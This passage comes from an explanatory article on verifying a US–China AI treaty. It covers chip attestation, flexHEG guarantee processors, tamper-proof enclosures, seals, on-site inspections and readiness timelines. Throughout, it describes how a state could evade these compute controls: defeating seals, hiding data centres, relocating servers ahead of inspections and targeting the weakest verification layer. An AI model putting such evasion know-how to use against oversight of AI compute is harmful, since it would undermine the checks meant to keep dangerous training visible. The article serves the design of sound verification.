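The fourth challenge undermines even a routine attestation, because the verifier relies on the maker's signed list of correct firmware values. If Huawei signed the list for its own chips, Washington would be checking the suspect's firmware against values the suspect had supplied. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states produce the correct values together. The states would also have to remove the designer's usual power to sign new firmware alone.

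To look for hardware Trojans, inspectors could take a random sample of chips, remove the layers one by one, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published design. This destroys the chips, but a small sample can be enough. If a state had altered 5,000 chips out of 100,000, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $40,000 each, those 59 chips would cost about $2.4 million. Examining them is the expensive part, because modern chips can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem.

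They therefore want six layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal a violation without the others.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it did | The suspect may control the chip's design |
| Network taps | A separate device samples the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
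| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings do not fit the declared work | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report cheating | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose a project | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

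The two states could examine the taps and sensors together before installing them, and could add them to existing chips. But a tap that recorded 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or analyse it immediately. The last three layers need little new technology. They work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers and make a secret easier to keep.

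If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But a state that wants to cheat will look for the task that the layers do worst. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work took place, testing whether it obeyed the rules, making sure that the declared data centres did nothing else, and finding any hidden ones. If the layers had an 87.5% chance of catching a violation in each of the first three tasks and a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build a hidden data centre and face only a 30% chance of being caught.

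The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. They would not if one state-controlled company made both the chips and the sensors.

### The flexHEG proposal

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would have a second chip, examined by both states, do the reporting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip, its memory and this "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. The processor could then sign a statement about the work, for example that training a certain model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the model. If somebody tried to break in, the enclosure would erase its secrets, including the signing key. It could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip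 to disable it permanently.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such processors could count operations across many chips. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept one running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would then add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. To avoid this double counting, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip and sends the full list with the data. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip, so both lists show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000.

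The main advantage of this arrangement is that the verifier has to understand a small, simple processor with a public design instead of an entire accelerator. The two states still have to make sure the factory builds the design they approved. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests placing cameras and international overseers in the factory, locking some of the equipment so it can make only the approved chip, and giving outside researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. Petrie and Aarne add that an enclosure could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would vote on every decision. They admit that this would also give a hostile manufacturer another opportunity for sabotage.

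The states must also agree on who can change the firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough of the parties have signed it. If both states must sign, neither can secretly change the rules, but either can block the repair of a dangerous flaw. Petrie and colleagues also mention an option in which the chip stops working unless it receives an update every three months or so. A state could then disable its rival's chips by refusing to sign, a power China accused Washington of wanting. Petrie and colleagues also offer a version that can verify chips but not stop them, and after the H20 dispute it is hard to imagine either state accepting anything stronger at first.

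Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough for verification alone. Only a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip. The first part of the flexHEG series calls for devices that resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries", but in the second part, Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. They find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device, which would determine whether a state could cheat with thousands of chips or only a few.

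### What happened to earlier enclosures

IBM has sold secure coprocessors to banks since the 1990s. These are small computers that hold cryptographic keys inside a sealed enclosure. A fine mesh of conductors and other sensors detect tampering, and a battery lets the device erase its keys even when unplugged. The IBM 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4 of the American FIPS 140 standard, two levels above the H100. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at that level, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

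In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from the 4758 without breaching its enclosure. They exploited a flaw in the banking software that IBM supplied for it, using a circuit board that cost about $1,000. IBM corrected the software in early 2002. This kind of failure is at least as likely in a flexHEG, because its guarantee processor would run more complicated software than a bank's coprocessor, and its owners would keep changing that software as AI methods changed.

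IBM's enclosures have a good record, but it may not carry over to AI chips. A state that had broken one would have no reason to disclose it. IBM and Private Machines also reveal little about how their protection works, but a rival state will not trust a flexHEG unless it can study the design. An accelerator also gives off far more heat than a bank's coprocessor. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving room for an attacker's tools.

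False alarms would cost more as well. Temperatures below about −15 °C could set off the 4758's sensors, so its owners had to protect it from the cold in transit. If one in a thousand flexHEG enclosures mistakenly destroyed its accelerator each year, a state with 100,000 of them would lose 100 accelerators a year, worth $4 million at $40,000 each.

Payment terminals have a worse record. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson tested two models widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed the payment industry's security evaluations, yet the team could record card details and PINs from them with cheap equipment and basic technical skills. Most of the tamper sensors worked as intended, but they did not protect everything that mattered. Ingenico replied that the attack required specialist knowledge and that criminals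 could not repeat it on a large scale. Drimer and his colleagues also blamed the certification process, because manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products. Under a treaty, each state should therefore choose its own laboratory to test the other's enclosures.

Seals are the simplest form of tamper evidence. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to open seals and close them again without leaving a trace an inspector would notice. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) describes results for 244 kinds, some of them used for nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all of them, typically in about a minute with a few dollars' worth of supplies. Johnston thought that small changes to the seals and better training for inspectors would have stopped many of the attacks.

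Petrie and Aarne know that people have defeated older seals, but they argue that nobody could easily do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Johnston's figures suggest that the labour required would not be enough to prevent this, since ten people spending one minute on each seal could open and reclose 10,000 seals in about 17 hours. But they would have to work in front of cameras that the other state also trusts, so the cameras provide much of the protection.

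Johnston also proposed a better kind of seal, which holds a secret from the start and erases it when somebody opens the seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, and an intruder can remove or repair that evidence. To defeat Johnston's seal, the intruder would have to restore a secret that no longer exists. The same idea underlies an enclosure that erases its signing key and one that derives the key from the electrical properties of its own wall, as a coating PUF does.

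### What inspectors can add

Unlike an official in Washington, an inspector in the data centre can disconnect a server from every network and then send it a challenge over a cable, which rules out a relay to a chip elsewhere. The inspector can also count the machines, examine the enclosures and take samples away. The host will worry that the inspector's equipment is a spying device, so both states would have to examine it beforehand. Baker and colleagues note that host-country staff accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits for similar reasons.

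*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, in which one state can demand to see a site it finds suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member has requested one, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. Random visits avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

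Inspectors can also make up for imperfect seals by choosing chips at random. Suppose a state has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 enclosures, inspectors examine 300 per visit, and they recognise a tampered enclosure one time in ten. They would have a 26% chance of catching the state in one visit and a 91% chance over eight visits with fresh samples. This method fails if the state can open the enclosures without leaving any trace.

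The more notice a host state gets before an inspection, the more time it has to hide a violation. If it had moved 1,000 servers from a declared data centre to a secret one, and 50 technicians could each reinstall one server an hour, returning them all would take 20 hours. A day's notice would be enough to hide the move, but inspectors who gave two hours' notice would find about 900 servers missing.

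After the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a site that its inspectors regularly visited. In response, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit many other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site where they are already working. Since the 1980s, some operators of uranium enrichment plants have also accepted unannounced visits to the halls that contain their most secret equipment. AI companies that say short-notice visits would expose their secrets will have to explain why the same compromise could not work for them.

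The IAEA also bases the frequency of its checks on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. An AI treaty could follow the same principle. Baker and colleagues assume that a large training run uses thousands of chips for several months, so a check every few weeks could catch one before it finished. An annual check might come after the state had trained the model and copied it elsewhere.

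Chips are harder to trace than plutonium because they are not radioactive and, as Ansari notes, border guards cannot detect them with passive sensors. Inspectors also need to know where to go, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty would fail there first. They cite estimates by Epoch AI, which had located the data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and linked 15.7 million chips to an owner. Epoch had concentrated on large sites, so governments could probably find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, a state could train them in smaller buildings that look like any others.

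Inspectors can verify that a state's declared chips are switched off without trusting the hardware, because they can check whether a building is drawing power without reading the chips' firmware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a state to switch off chips whose work inspectors could not verify well enough. Inspectors or approved devices would then continually confirm that the chips stayed off. The state would lose the use of those chips, though, so it is unlikely to accept this for chips that its companies or armed forces depend on.

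### How long it would take

The estimates of readiness differ mostly because their authors have different equipment in mind.

| Source | What has to be ready | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators | 1 to 3 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | flexHEG hardware built into most chips used for frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker starts work |
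| Ansari | On-chip metering, flexHEG and similar treaty mechanisms | 6 to 8 years or more |
| Harack and colleagues | Verified rules for computing in data centres | Not possible now, but possible after five years of serious effort |

Petrie and Aarne reach the second figure by adding one to four years for chipmakers to put the new hardware into all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to replace the older ones in frontier work. They had hoped to see flexHEG devices in large numbers by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari still rated flexHEG as needing research and development, because nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attack. Ansari considered physical inspection ready to use.

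Ansari also thinks a treaty can require new security features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. Development is estimated to take 18 months to four years, and the chips would then take an estimated four more years to spread. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034, which could be too late if the period ends in about 2032.

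Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative. They reach their five-year estimate even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms improve rapidly. One of their schemes could begin before new AI chips replace old ones. The states would install simple verification devices in existing data centres, and a separate data centre that both states had checked would analyse the results without revealing secrets.

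The hopeful estimates are not fully independent, because Onni Aarne helped write both the Oxford report and the flexHEG series. No government has yet met the condition of "serious effort". Baker and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Oxford report, give no date. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress, but think states could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation.

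Koopmanschap and Barten disagree with this caution about declared data centres. They consider inspectors, cameras, sensors and chip features sufficient, since a state can always cut the power as a last resort. Their argument is persuasive if the treaty only has to stop forbidden work and both states would accept a shutdown. If the states want to keep running secret projects in their data centres while proving that those projects are permitted, they still need a device that both trust, and nobody has built one yet.
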